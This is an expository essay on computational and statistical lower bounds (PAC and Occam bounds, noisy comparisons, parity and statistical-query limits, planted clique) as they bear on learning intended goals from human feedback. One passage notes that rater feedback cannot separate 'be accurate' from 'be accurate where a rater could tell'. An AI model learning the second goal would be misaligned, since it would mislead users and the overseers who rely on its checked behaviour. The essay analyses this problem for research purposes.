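# Computational lower bounds and learning intended goals from limited human feedback

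## Learning a goal from feedback as a learning problem

Computational learning theory studies how much data and computing time a program needs to find a rule from examples. Leslie Valiant gave the field its central definition in 1984. Developers first train a language model to predict a very large body of text (pretraining), then train it on a much smaller body of human feedback, which is meant to teach it what people want from it. This second stage is a learning problem of the kind that computational learning theory studies.

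An *oversight signal* is any feedback meant to teach a system what people want, such as a label, score, comparison, demonstration or critique. The *intended goal* is the rule or reward that the people giving feedback want the system to follow. It also covers cases they never label, which cause much of the difficulty.

A lower bound is a proof that no method can do a task with less than some amount of a resource. Developers get useful behaviour from modest amounts of feedback, even though the lower bounds on learning rules from labels can make teaching goals look impractical. The natural explanation is that the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining. It is much less clear whether pretraining removes the barriers or only replaces them with a need for pretraining data and for trust that the model is already biased towards the right rules.

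### Rules, labels and PAC learning

An input $x$ is, for example, a request together with a model's answer to it. A labelled example is an input plus a label, which for now is either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". A rule $h$ assigns a label to every input, and the hypothesis class $H$ is a set of rules that may include the right one. Inputs are drawn at random from a distribution $D$. The error of a rule is the probability that it mislabels a new input from $D$.

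A learner, here an algorithm, PAC-learns the class $H$ if, for every error level $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, there is some number $m$ of independent labelled examples from which it produces, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a rule with error at most $\varepsilon$. The same $m$ must work for every distribution of examples and whichever rule in $H$ is correct. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where $\delta$ corresponds to "probably" and $\varepsilon$ to "approximately". The *sample complexity* is the smallest $m$ that works when computing time is unlimited.

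This guarantee is weaker than it may look when the rule is a goal. An error of 1% can mean one mistake in a hundred on every sort of request, or a mistake on every request of some rare and important sort. The guarantee also covers only fresh inputs from the same $D$. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, describes the independent draw of examples from $D$ as the only unverifiable assumption in his results. That is a big assumption for a system that will meet requests unlike any its raters saw.

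### How many labels suffice

Suppose the labels are always right and the right rule is somewhere in $H$. A rule with error above $\varepsilon$ agrees with one random label with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and with $m$ independent labels with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such bad rules. So the chance that any of them survives all $m$ labels is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Require this to be no more than $\delta$, solve for $m$, and the result is

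$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With that many labels, any rule that fits them all is accurate enough. Learning from examples is possible because the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. Squaring the number of candidate rules only doubles the first term.

The argument treats all rules alike, and it need not. A *prior* is a weighting $P(h)$ over possible rules, adding up to 1, that a learner brings before it sees any feedback. Allow each rule the failure chance $\delta P(h)$ instead of an equal share. The total is still $\delta$, and the number of labels that suffices for the right rule $h$ becomes

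$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The learner now has to pick, among the rules that fit the labels, the one with the greatest weight. That rule weighs at least as much as the right rule, so the right rule's weight determines how many labels are enough. This is the noiseless form of the Occam bound. The name comes from a particular prior, described in McAllester's *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013), that gives each rule $h$ the weight $2^{-|h|}$, where $|h|$ is the number of bits needed to name it. Under this prior, rules with shorter names can be learned from fewer labels.

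Suppose there are $2^{1000}$ candidate rules and we want 1% error with 99% confidence. Without a preference among the rules, $\ln|H|$ is 693.1 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 4.6, so the bound is 697.8 divided by 0.01, or about 69,800 labels. But even if the prior weight on the right rule is only $2^{-20}$, less than one in a million, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is 13.9 and about 1,850 labels suffice.

A weight of 1 on the right rule would bring the figure down to 461, which is the price of checking a single rule chosen in advance. (If only one rule is possible, the learner can announce it without seeing any data. That is why a lower bound always concerns a family of rules and never one rule on its own.)

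The guarantee holds whether or not the prior is true. McAllester assumes no relationship between the learner's bias and the situations that occur in nature, and Langford puts "prior" in quotation marks for the same reason. The only firm condition is that the weights are set before the labels come in. However, a bad prior increases the number of labels needed. If the right rule had weight $2^{-5000}$, the bound would require about 347,000 labels, five times as many as with no preference. A prior also can't favour every rule, because the weights add up to 1. At most $2^{20}$ of the $2^{1000}$ rules, about a million, can have a weight of $2^{-20}$ or more.

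These numbers of labels suffice, but an easy problem may need fewer. Langford proves that for any prior, the Occam bound is almost exactly right on some learning problems, so nobody can improve it much without using more information about the problem.

The formula also counts only labels. No computer could test $2^{1000}$ rules one by one, but a learner that could list the rules in decreasing order of weight would reach one of weight $2^{-20}$ within about a million tries, which takes a computer little time. So a strong prior can save computing time as well as labels, but only if its form lets the learner find the high-weight rules directly. The formula does not account for where the prior came from or how much work went into making it.

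### Comparisons, bits and noisy raters

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade either one. A *pairwise comparison* is a judgement of this kind: a rater sees two items and picks one. The standard way to turn a pile of such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every item $i$ has a positive score $p_i$ and

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}, \qquad r_i = \ln p_i.$$

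In training on human feedback, $r_i$ serves as the reward. Raters pick an answer 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 51% of the time if it is higher by 0.04. These probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so no number of comparisons can reveal a constant added to every reward. This is harmless because the constant does not affect which answer is best.

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. After $n$ comparisons, there are at most $2^n$ possible records of the raters' choices. Identifying one rule among $2^{1000}$ equally likely ones therefore takes at least 1,000 comparisons, regardless of the learner's algorithm or computing power.

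A comparison carries at most one bit, and only when the rater's choice is perfectly predictable from the goal. At 73% agreement, it carries only about 0.16 bits about which of the two answers is better.

As agreement approaches a coin toss the cost climbs steeply. Suppose raters pick answer A with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$. Over $m$ comparisons the share of votes for A will scatter around that value with a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt{m})$. The lean towards A stands out only once the scatter is smaller than the lean, which happens when $m$ exceeds $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$. Being confident takes a few times more. Langford's interval for an observed frequency has a half-width of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2m}$, and setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

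$$m = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

At 99% confidence, it takes about 265 comparisons to detect a 60–40 lean and about 26,500 to detect a 51–49 lean. No better way of counting can avoid this, because each comparison with a lean of $\varepsilon$ gives only about $2.9\varepsilon^2$ bits of information about the lean's direction. At 51–49, that is one bit per 3,500 comparisons, roughly.

The noiseless bound had $1/\varepsilon$ where this rule has $1/\varepsilon^2$. When labels are always right, one contradiction eliminates a rule for good. When labels are noisy no single label eliminates anything, and the learner has to wait for averages to settle. In its general form, which allows for noise, the Occam bound has the same square in it: the true error exceeds the error on the training labels by at most

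$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

In the example above, reducing that excess to 1% would take about 3.5 million labels without a preference among the rules, and about 92,000 with the prior. The prior still reduces the number of labels by a factor of 38, but many more are needed than before.

### Three ways to fail

*A Short Tutorial on the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning* (Misiakiewicz, 2025) names three limits on a trained model: the model may be unable to express the right rule, the sample may be too small, or finding a good rule may take too long. The tutorial largely ignores the first limit because modern networks can express an enormous range of rules. When the rule is a person's goal, a different problem replaces that first limit, and expressive networks do not solve it.

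Feedback may not determine the goal. For example, if raters mark summaries only of articles short enough for them to check, "be accurate" and "be accurate where a rater could tell" both fit every label they will ever give. *Identifiability* is the property that unlimited feedback of a given kind would single out one rule. When a goal lacks this property, as some do, neither more labels of the same kind nor a faster computer will help distinguish the rules that fit. A prior will still favor one of the two rules, but nothing in the feedback shows that it favors the right one.

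Another possible problem is that enough feedback would determine the goal, but there is too little of it. Raters are slow and cost money, they disagree, and the cases that matter most may rarely come up. The bounds above measure this shortage, and the benefit of a good prior is clearest here.

The remaining possibility is that the labels are sufficient but extracting the goal from them takes too long. A *computational-statistical gap* occurs when the data suffice to find the answer but no fast algorithm for finding it is known, or is believed to exist. Large families of fast learners fail on some very simple targets, such as parities, even when the data suffice.

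The severity of this failure can depend on what the learner is allowed to output. A *proper* learner must output a rule from $H$, while an *improper* learner may output anything that predicts well. Misiakiewicz gives the classic example, in which $H$ contains the rules of the form "(this and this and this) or (that and that) or (those)", where each of the three bracketed groups can combine any number of conditions on $d$ yes-or-no features. Leonard Pitt and Valiant showed in 1988 that no fast algorithm learns this class properly, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP (the problems whose solutions are quick to check).

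But multiplying out the brackets turns any such rule into a long list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "at least one of these three". A learner can easily learn such a list by starting with every possible condition and striking out each one that some acceptable example violates.

The improper learner is faster but needs more labels. With 100 features there are at most $3^{300}$ rules of the original form, and the noiseless bound gives about 33,000 labels for 1% error and 99% confidence. The improper learner has 1.3 million possible conditions and hence $2^{1.3\text{ million}}$ possible lists, for which the same bound gives about 91 million labels. Misiakiewicz compares this to deep learning, where networks far larger than the task requires seem to be easier to train. A proof of hardness for proper learners alone tells us little about neural networks, because they don't have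 to output a rule of the original form.

### Conditional and unconditional lower bounds

The claim that 1,000 bits take at least 1,000 comparisons is *unconditional* because it follows from counting and assumes nothing unproved. Unconditional bounds on computing time also exist, but mostly for restricted families of algorithms. As Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), researchers lack the tools to prove strong bounds for all algorithms, so they rely on hypotheses such as P ≠ NP, which holds that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly. A *conditional* lower bound is a proof that a task is hard if such a hypothesis is true. The usual proof shows how to turn a fast learner into a fast solver for a problem assumed to be hard. Misiakiewicz describes one by Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov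 that uses a public-key code. Anyone can encrypt their own messages to produce as many labelled examples of decryption as they like, so a fast proper or improper learner for a class containing the decryption rule would break the code. However, the hard examples are encrypted messages, which do not look much like the data that people want to learn from.

Computational hardness hypotheses can turn out to be false. In a 2016 post, Fortnow mentioned the strong exponential time hypothesis and thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove such assumptions in the near future. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI disproved both that hypothesis and the weaker exponential time hypothesis. The weaker one held that 3-SAT, a basic problem about satisfying logical formulas, needs time $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables for some constant $c > 0$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second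 refutation, which an internal Claude model found.

Every lower bound that assumed either hypothesis has lost its support, though Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the bounds may still be true. Little has changed in practice so far. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. P ≠ NP remains open, and Pitt and Valiant's result about proper learners is unaffected because it never relied on the exponential time hypothesis.

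## Parity and the limits of statistical queries

Parity is the standard example of a rule that a few labels determine and that large families of learning algorithms still cannot find. Each input is a list of $n$ yes-or-no features, with $x_i=-1$ if feature $i$ is present and $x_i=+1$ if it is absent. The label is the product of the features in a hidden set $S$:

$$\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i.$$

The label is therefore $+1$ when an even number of the hidden features are present and $-1$ when an odd number are. In the standard problem, each feature is present independently with probability 1/2, and the learner has to find $S$.

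Finding only some of a parity function's hidden features does not improve a learner's predictions. A learner that has found nine of ten still predicts no better than a coin toss, because the missing feature reverses the label half the time.

Suppose each label is the parity of 10 hidden features out of 1,000. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ candidate sets, so specifying one takes 78 bits. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each wrong candidate has a one-in-two chance of fitting the label on a random input. After 85 such labels, the chance that any wrong candidate still fits is below 1%, so all the difficulty is in searching for the right one.

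### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns introduced the *statistical query* (SQ) model in 1993. An algorithm in this model specifies a function $\varphi(x,y)$ of an input and its label, with values between $-1$ and $1$, and a *tolerance* $\tau$. It receives some number within $\tau$ of the true average of $\varphi$ over all labelled examples, but never sees an individual example. For instance, it can query how often the label is $+1$ and feature 7 is present. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003) point out in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that anyone with data can answer such a query by averaging $\varphi$ over roughly $1/\tau^2$ examples.

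Kearns wanted a general way to design algorithms that tolerate wrong labels, and relying on averages provides one. If each label flips with probability $\eta$, every correlation with the label is multiplied by $1-2\eta$, and the algorithm can correct for this by dividing by the same factor. So any SQ algorithm also works on randomly corrupted labels.

Blum, Furst and colleagues (1994) observed in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* that almost every class with a known efficient PAC learner also had an efficient SQ learner, with parity the notable exception. Kearns had already proved that SQ algorithms cannot learn parity efficiently, and Blum and colleagues generalised his argument, according to Szörényi (2009) in *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning*.

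### Why one query eliminates so few parities

The proof is short, and Wong, in *Statistical Query Framework*, sets it out in steps. Labels are $+1$ or $-1$, so any query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part that multiplies it:

$$\varphi(x,y)=g(x)+y\,h(x),\qquad g(x)=\frac{\varphi(x,1)+\varphi(x,-1)}{2},\quad h(x)=\frac{\varphi(x,1)-\varphi(x,-1)}{2}.$$

The average of $g$ does not depend on the hidden set $S$, so the query can reveal information about $S$ only through the average of $y\,h(x)$, which is the correlation between $h$ and the parity $\chi_S$.

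Now take two different sets $S$ and $T$ and multiply their parities. A feature in both sets appears twice in the product and cancels, since $x_i^2=1$. What remains is the parity of the features that belong to exactly one of the sets. There is at least one such feature, and it is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, so the product averages zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\chi_T(x)]=0.$$

Different parities are thus uncorrelated. In geometric terms they are perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the space of functions on the inputs. The squared components of a vector along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than its squared length (this is Parseval's theorem), and $h$ never leaves the range from $-1$ to $1$, so

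$$\sum_S \mathbb{E}[h(x)\chi_S(x)]^2\le\mathbb{E}[h(x)^2]\le 1.$$

The squared correlations of the parities with $h$ sum to at most 1, so at most $1/\tau^2$ parities can have a correlation of size $\tau$ or more with $h$. For all the other parities, the average of $g$ is a correct answer to the query to within the tolerance.

If every query returns that uninformative answer, each one rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates, so the algorithm needs about $N\tau^2$ queries to narrow $N$ candidates down to one.

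In the example, a tolerance of 0.001 lets a query rule out at most a million of the $2.6\times10^{23}$ candidates, so ruling them all out takes about $2.6\times10^{17}$ queries. A finer tolerance reduces the number of queries but requires more data for each. If a computer answers $N\tau^2$ queries by averaging $1/\tau^2$ examples for each, it processes about $N$ examples in total whatever $\tau$ is, which is as much work as trying the candidates one at a time.

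### SQ dimension

The argument uses little about parity beyond the large number of uncorrelated rules. Blum and colleagues turned this into a general measure. The *SQ dimension* of a class $H$ under a distribution $D$ is the largest number $d$ such that $H$ contains $d$ rules $f_1,\dots,f_d$, every two of which satisfy

$$\left|\Pr_D[f_i=f_j]-\Pr_D[f_i\ne f_j]\right|\le\frac{1}{d^3}.$$

Their theorem holds for $d\ge16$. If every query has a tolerance of at least $d^{-1/3}$, an algorithm needs at least $d^{1/3}/2$ queries to bring its error below $1/2-1/d^3$. Guessing has an error of 1/2, so an algorithm that makes fewer queries can do at most slightly better than guessing. For the ten hidden features, the theorem gives a lower bound of 32 million queries at a tolerance of about $1.6\times10^{-8}$. The direct argument for parity gives 64 million at the same tolerance, so allowing for slight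 correlations only halves the bound.

Conversely, $d$ queries of tolerance $1/(3d^3)$ are enough to do slightly better than guessing. The algorithm takes a largest possible set of nearly uncorrelated rules and measures the correlation of the labels with each. At least one correlation must be noticeable, since otherwise the right rule could be added to the set to make it larger.

The theorem also covers classes that don't resemble parity. A decision tree of modest size can compute the parity of $\log_2 n$ features, and the number of ways to choose those features grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. So no efficient SQ algorithm can learn decision trees even slightly better than guessing on uniformly random inputs. The same is true of "(this and this) or (that and that)" rules if the number of brackets is unlimited. These results do not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved hypothesis.

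### The exception: solving equations

If the labels are always right, a computer can find the hidden set $S$ in about a second. When each feature is written as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and each label as 1 for odd and 0 for even, each example becomes a linear equation modulo 2 in which the unknowns are whether each feature is in $S$. About 1,010 random examples almost always determine all 1,000 unknowns. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations to cancel unknowns, solves $m$ equations in $d$ unknowns in time proportional to $md^2$ (*Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications*, 2026), or around a billion elementary operations here.

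This does not contradict the lower bound, because Gaussian elimination is not an SQ algorithm. It adds particular examples together and relies on their exact labels, information that an average over all examples does not contain.

Elimination also uses more labels than the problem requires, about 1,010 instead of 85. Chen, Shu and Zhou (2024), in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, know of no polynomial-time algorithm that finds $\log n$ hidden features when the number of perfectly labelled examples is much smaller than $n$. Polynomial-time algorithms therefore seem to need more labels than the problem requires, even when the labels contain no errors.

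### Parity with noisy labels

Now let each label be wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others. This is the problem of *learning parity with noise*, on which cryptographers have built several encryption schemes. Adding examples together compounds their errors. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman show that the sum of $s$ labels is correct with probability

$$\frac12+\frac12(1-2\eta)^s.$$

Gaussian elimination on 1,000 unknowns typically adds together about 500 examples to isolate one unknown. At 10% noise, the resulting label is correct with probability about $10^{-49}$ above one half.

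An obvious remedy is to draw 1,000 examples, solve as if all their labels were right, check the solution on fresh examples, and start again if it fails. This takes about 23,000 attempts at 1% noise, which is feasible, but about $10^{46}$ at 10% noise.

The algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman keeps the sums short. It divides the features into blocks and sorts the examples by their values in the last block. Adding two examples that agree there sets the block to zero. The algorithm repeats this on the next block until a single feature is left, and the summed label is then weak evidence of whether that feature belongs to $S$. Combining the evidence from many such sums gives a reliable answer. With the block sizes in their proof, 1,000 features require sums of only about 16 examples, compared with about 500 for elimination, but the algorithm needs more than $2^{200}$ examples to find ones that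 agree on such large blocks.

In general the algorithm takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time and as many examples, which is slightly better than trying all $2^n$ parities. If the hidden features all lie among the first $c\log n\log\log n$, for a suitable constant $c$, it runs in polynomial time despite the noise, although no efficient SQ algorithm exists for this case. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman thereby settled the question of whether a problem can be efficiently learnable with noise but not with statistical queries.

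Vadim Lyubashevsky later reduced the number of examples to $n^{1+\gamma}$, for any small constant $\gamma>0$, but his algorithm takes longer to run, $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, describe his algorithm and the earlier one as still the best after more than 20 years. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), repeated elimination is still the fastest method for noise rates well below $1/\log n$, taking time about $e^{\eta n}$.

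Knowing that only $k$ features are hidden helps to a limited extent. Trying every set of $k$ features takes roughly $(n/k)^k$ steps. At a constant noise rate, the best algorithm in the survey by Chen and colleagues uses fast matrix multiplication and takes at most about $(n/k)^{0.8k}$ steps. For 10 hidden features among 1,000, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number of steps from $10^{20}$ to $10^{16}$.

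Chen and colleagues give a simple, faster algorithm for low noise. It picks a random subset of about $k/\eta$ features, assumes that the subset contains all the hidden ones, and runs elimination on the subset alone. A smaller system needs fewer correct labels, so each attempt is more likely to succeed when the assumption holds. The total time is about $(\eta n/k)^k$.

The running times of all these methods still have $k$ in the exponent. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) states that no known algorithm, even with unlimited examples, learns a noisy parity of $k$ features in time $n^{o(k)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $k$. Researchers conjecture that no such algorithm exists, and they have proved the corresponding statement for SQ algorithms.

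Sparse parity with noise, also called noisy $k$-XOR, is a similar problem with a confusingly similar name, but it has few features in each *equation* and usually many in the hidden set. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2024) warn against confusing the two in *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations*. Noisy $k$-XOR still shows why lower bounds for restricted families of algorithms call for caution. Low-degree tests, which are often used to predict hardness, wrongly classify it as hard in cases that elimination solves, as Bangachev (2026) explains in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*. The SQ bound also fails to account for algebraic methods.

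### When gradient descent is an SQ method

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient, which is how the average loss on a batch of examples changes with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that loss. The gradient is an average over examples, so updating one weight amounts to one statistical query. In *Average-case statistical query algorithms*, Boix-Adserà counts queries this way, multiplying the number of weights by the number of steps.

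A network with a billion weights, trained for a million steps, thus makes $10^{15}$ queries. At a tolerance of 0.001, these queries rule out at most $10^{21}$ of the $2.6\times10^{23}$ candidates in the example. If the hidden set is random, the chance that any query returns an informative answer is below 0.4%.

This count assumes that small differences in the gradient are lost in error. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) worked out when this holds in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*. Suppose each component of the gradient lies between $-1$ and $1$, and let $\rho$ be the rounding error in each component and $b$ the number of examples in a batch. For a model with $p$ weights trained for $T$ steps, if $b\rho^2$ is larger than a constant times $\log(Tp/\delta)$, then $Tp$ statistical queries of tolerance $\rho/8$ can match what training achieves, up to an error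 of $\delta$. The SQ bound therefore applies to gradient descent when the batches are large enough and the arithmetic coarse enough to meet this condition.

If $b\rho<1/8$, the bound no longer applies. Gradient descent on a suitable network can then imitate *any* learning algorithm that works from examples, including Gaussian elimination, with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps and the size of the network. This works because the share of a batch with some property is always a multiple of $1/b$, so a sufficiently precise average gives the exact number of examples with that property. By refining the property step by step, the procedure can isolate a single example and recover it. With one example per batch, an error just below 1/8 is small enough. With 1,000 examples, the error must be below 1/8,000. The theorems do not settle the range between the two conditions.

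The bound does not apply to exact gradients for the same reason, even if they are averaged over the whole population. Blum and colleagues had noticed that this was true of queries with zero tolerance. On uniformly random inputs, an algorithm can use such a query to check whether a particular labelled example has a probability above zero, and so find the label of any input.

However, Abbe and colleagues built the algorithm to be imitated into the wiring of their networks. Their theorem proves that small batches can escape the SQ bound, but it gives no reason to expect that an ordinary network, started from random weights, will do so.

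### Networks that learned small parities

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested ordinary networks on parities of 2, 3 or 4 hidden features out of 10, 20 or 30. They tried 15 configurations, from single neurons with an oscillating response to two-layer networks 1,000 units wide, with batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples. With at least one of four learning rates, every combination solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16.

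These problems were small, and even the hardest, 4 features among 30, has only 27,405 candidate sets, or about 15 bits. The number of steps grew roughly as $n^{\alpha k}$ for a small constant $\alpha$, and the exponent grew on larger problems. So the networks came close to the limit for SQ algorithms but did not beat it, even with batches of a single example, where the theorem of Abbe and colleagues shows that beating it is possible in principle.

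In a typical run, the error stayed near 50% for most of training and then fell suddenly. This pattern does not appear to come from random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million trials of one setup.

They traced the success to a slight difference in the gradients at the start of training. In a single neuron whose weights all start at 1, the gradient for a hidden feature depends on the correlation between a majority vote of all features and the parity of the other $k-1$ hidden features. For an irrelevant feature, the parity has $k+1$ features. A majority vote correlates more strongly with smaller parities, so the hidden features get slightly larger gradients. The difference is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, and detecting it takes about $n^{k-1}$ examples. That is 27,000 examples for 4 hidden features among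 $n = 30$, and $10^{27}$ for 10 among $n = 1{,}000$.

While the error stays flat, the weights on the hidden features slowly grow. For a simplified network, Barak and colleagues proved that nearly all the training time passes before the error drops below 49%. A flat learning curve is therefore poor evidence that a network is learning nothing. Wider networks also did not shorten the flat period in proportion to their size, which they would have done if each unit had an independent chance of finding the features by luck.

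Later work has not removed $k$ from the exponent for uniformly random inputs with noisy labels. Networks can learn much longer parities efficiently if the training data include worked steps. They can also do so if the inputs are not uniform, as several results cited by Barak and colleagues had already shown.

### An approval rule with the structure of parity

Suppose raters approve of a confident answer when the evidence is strong and of a hedged answer when the evidence is weak, and disapprove otherwise. Approval is then a parity of two features, the strength of the evidence and whether the answer hedges. If strong and weak evidence are equally common, and half the answers hedge in either case, then neither feature alone predicts approval, but the two together determine it.

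Other circumstances can reverse the verdict again. For example, if the user asked for the strongest case on one side, a confident answer may be right and a hedged one wrong, even though the evidence is weak. Each circumstance that always reverses the verdict adds one feature to the parity.

With two relevant features among 1,000, there are 499,500 candidate pairs. A single query of tolerance 0.001 might rule out more than that, so the bound is no obstacle. Four relevant features require about 41,000 queries, which is still easy for a network. The bound becomes prohibitive only at around ten relevant features, and it is doubtful that raters could keep track of ten reversals. If they could, about 85 reliable labels would determine their rule, but training from scratch with large batches and coarse gradients would almost certainly fail to find it. Solving equations would not work either, because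 human labels are noisy. With a quarter of them wrong, repeated elimination on 1,000 features would take about $10^{125}$ attempts.

The conclusion depends heavily on the features being balanced and independent. Suppose instead that each is present in only 10% of answers. The label then has a covariance of about 0.048 with each of the ten relevant features and zero with the others. Several thousand labels would be enough to reveal this difference. Features of real answers are often rare or correlated with one another, so most approval rules that involve many features will produce correlations that a learner can detect and use.

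The bound also assumes that the learner does not choose its examples. If developers can choose the cases, they can show raters pairs of answers that differ in a single feature and see whether the verdict changes. A thousand such pairs, plus repeats to average out mistakes, are enough to identify every relevant feature. The pairs may be hard to construct, since rewriting an answer to change one feature tends to change others.

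A prior weakens the bound by shrinking the set of candidates. If pretraining has narrowed the features that might matter to 20, there are only 184,756 ways to choose ten of them, so the SQ bound at a tolerance of 0.001 no longer excludes anything. But this shortlist has to contain all ten correct features. If even one is missing, every parity built from the shortlist agrees with the raters exactly half the time, and no amount of feedback will distinguish a better candidate.

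## Planted clique and the gap between enough data and enough computing time

No known fast algorithm can solve noisy parity, however many labels it is given, at least when the number of hidden features grows with $n$. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the problem's size. Many other statistical problems become easy once the signal is strong enough. If the signal is too weak, no algorithm can find it, and if it is strong, a fast algorithm can. In between is a computational-statistical gap, where the data contain enough information to find the signal but no known fast algorithm can find it.

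The best-studied example is the *planted clique* problem. It starts with a random graph on $n$ vertices, where a separate fair coin toss decides whether an edge joins each pair. Adding every missing edge between $k$ randomly chosen vertices then turns them into a *clique*, a set in which every pair has an edge. The task is either to tell such a graph from a purely random one (detection) or to find the $k$ vertices (recovery).

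Purely random graphs contain cliques too, so a planted one has to be large enough to stand out. A given set of $k$ vertices has $k(k-1)/2$ pairs and forms a clique by chance with probability $2^{-k(k-1)/2}$. There are fewer than $n^k$ such sets, so the expected number of chance cliques is at most

$$n^k\,2^{-k(k-1)/2}=2^{\,k\left(\log_2 n-\frac{k-1}{2}\right)}.$$

The exponent is negative when $k$ exceeds $2\log_2 n+1$. A clique above that size is almost certainly the planted one, and a computer will find it by checking every set of $k$ vertices.

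For a million vertices, $2\log_2 n$ is about 40. This bound is loose, since the largest chance clique very probably has 33 vertices. The expected number of chance cliques with 40 vertices is about $2\times10^{-43}$, but there are $10^{192}$ sets of 40 vertices to check. A more efficient search, which grows cliques one vertex at a time and abandons dead ends, still visits about $10^{47}$ cliques.

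### Fast algorithms from √n

In a random graph with a million vertices, each vertex has about 500,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of 500. Belonging to a clique of 1,000 adds about 500 more, which is too little to pick out the members among a million vertices. Luděk Kučera observed in 1995 that the members have the most neighbours once the clique size $k$ is above a constant times $\sqrt{n\log n}$, which is roughly 9,000 here.

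Spectral methods do better because they use all the pairs at once. Let $A$ be the matrix with $+1$ for each pair that has an edge, $-1$ for each pair that does not, and zeros on the diagonal. For a vector $u$ of length 1, $u^{\top}Au$ is large if the vertices given weight by $u$ have more edges among themselves than expected by chance. Its maximum over all such $u$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$, which a computer can find quickly. This eigenvalue is about $2\sqrt n$ for a random graph with no planted clique, or 2,000 in the example.

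A vector spread evenly over the clique reaches $k-1$, so a clique of much more than 2,000 vertices can be detected from the largest eigenvalue. Some smaller cliques can be detected too, because the best vector can combine the clique with noise that happens to align with it. For $k$ above $\sqrt n$, the largest eigenvalue is about $k+n/k$, so a clique of 1,500 raises it from 2,000 to about 2,167. A clique smaller than $\sqrt n=1{,}000$ does not change it.

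In 1998, Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov used an eigenvector to recover planted cliques of at least $10\sqrt n$ vertices. They also showed how to find smaller cliques with more running time. Their method guesses two members of the clique and keeps only the vertices joined to both. This leaves about a quarter of the graph but the whole clique, so the clique size $k$ doubles relative to the square root of the number of vertices. Randomly guessing two members takes about $(n/k)^2$ tries, so halving the size of the clique multiplies the time by roughly $n$.

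This method can find cliques whose size is any fixed fraction of $\sqrt n$ in polynomial time. It can't find cliques of size $n^{0.49}$ in polynomial time, because the number of halvings and the exponent of the running time would both grow with $n$. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, review decades of work on the problem and know of no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques vanishingly small compared with $\sqrt n$.

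A good prior would change this. Suppose the clique has 40 members and a learner has already narrowed the million vertices to 1,600 candidates that include all 40. The clique is now as large as the square root of the number of candidates, which is about where fast methods start to work. The shortlist can even omit a few members, because once the learner has found 30, it can identify the other 10 as the vertices joined to all 30. A random outsider passes that test with probability $2^{-30}$. In the parity problem, by contrast, a shortlist that omits one relevant feature is useless.

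### Sparse principal component analysis

The same gap appears in ordinary statistics, where it can be stated in numbers of samples. Principal component analysis looks for the direction in which data vary most. In the sparse version, that direction involves only $s$ of $p$ features. Suppose the variance is 1 in every direction except the hidden one, where it is $1+\theta$ for some $\theta$ no larger than 1. Ignoring constants, an exhaustive search over sets of $s$ features detects the hidden direction from about

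$$\frac{s\log p}{\theta^2}\ \text{ samples, while the known fast methods need about }\ \frac{s^2\log p}{\theta^2}.$$

With 30 relevant features among a million and $\theta=1$, that is about 400 samples versus about 12,000. More data therefore makes faster computation possible here, but not for noisy parity.

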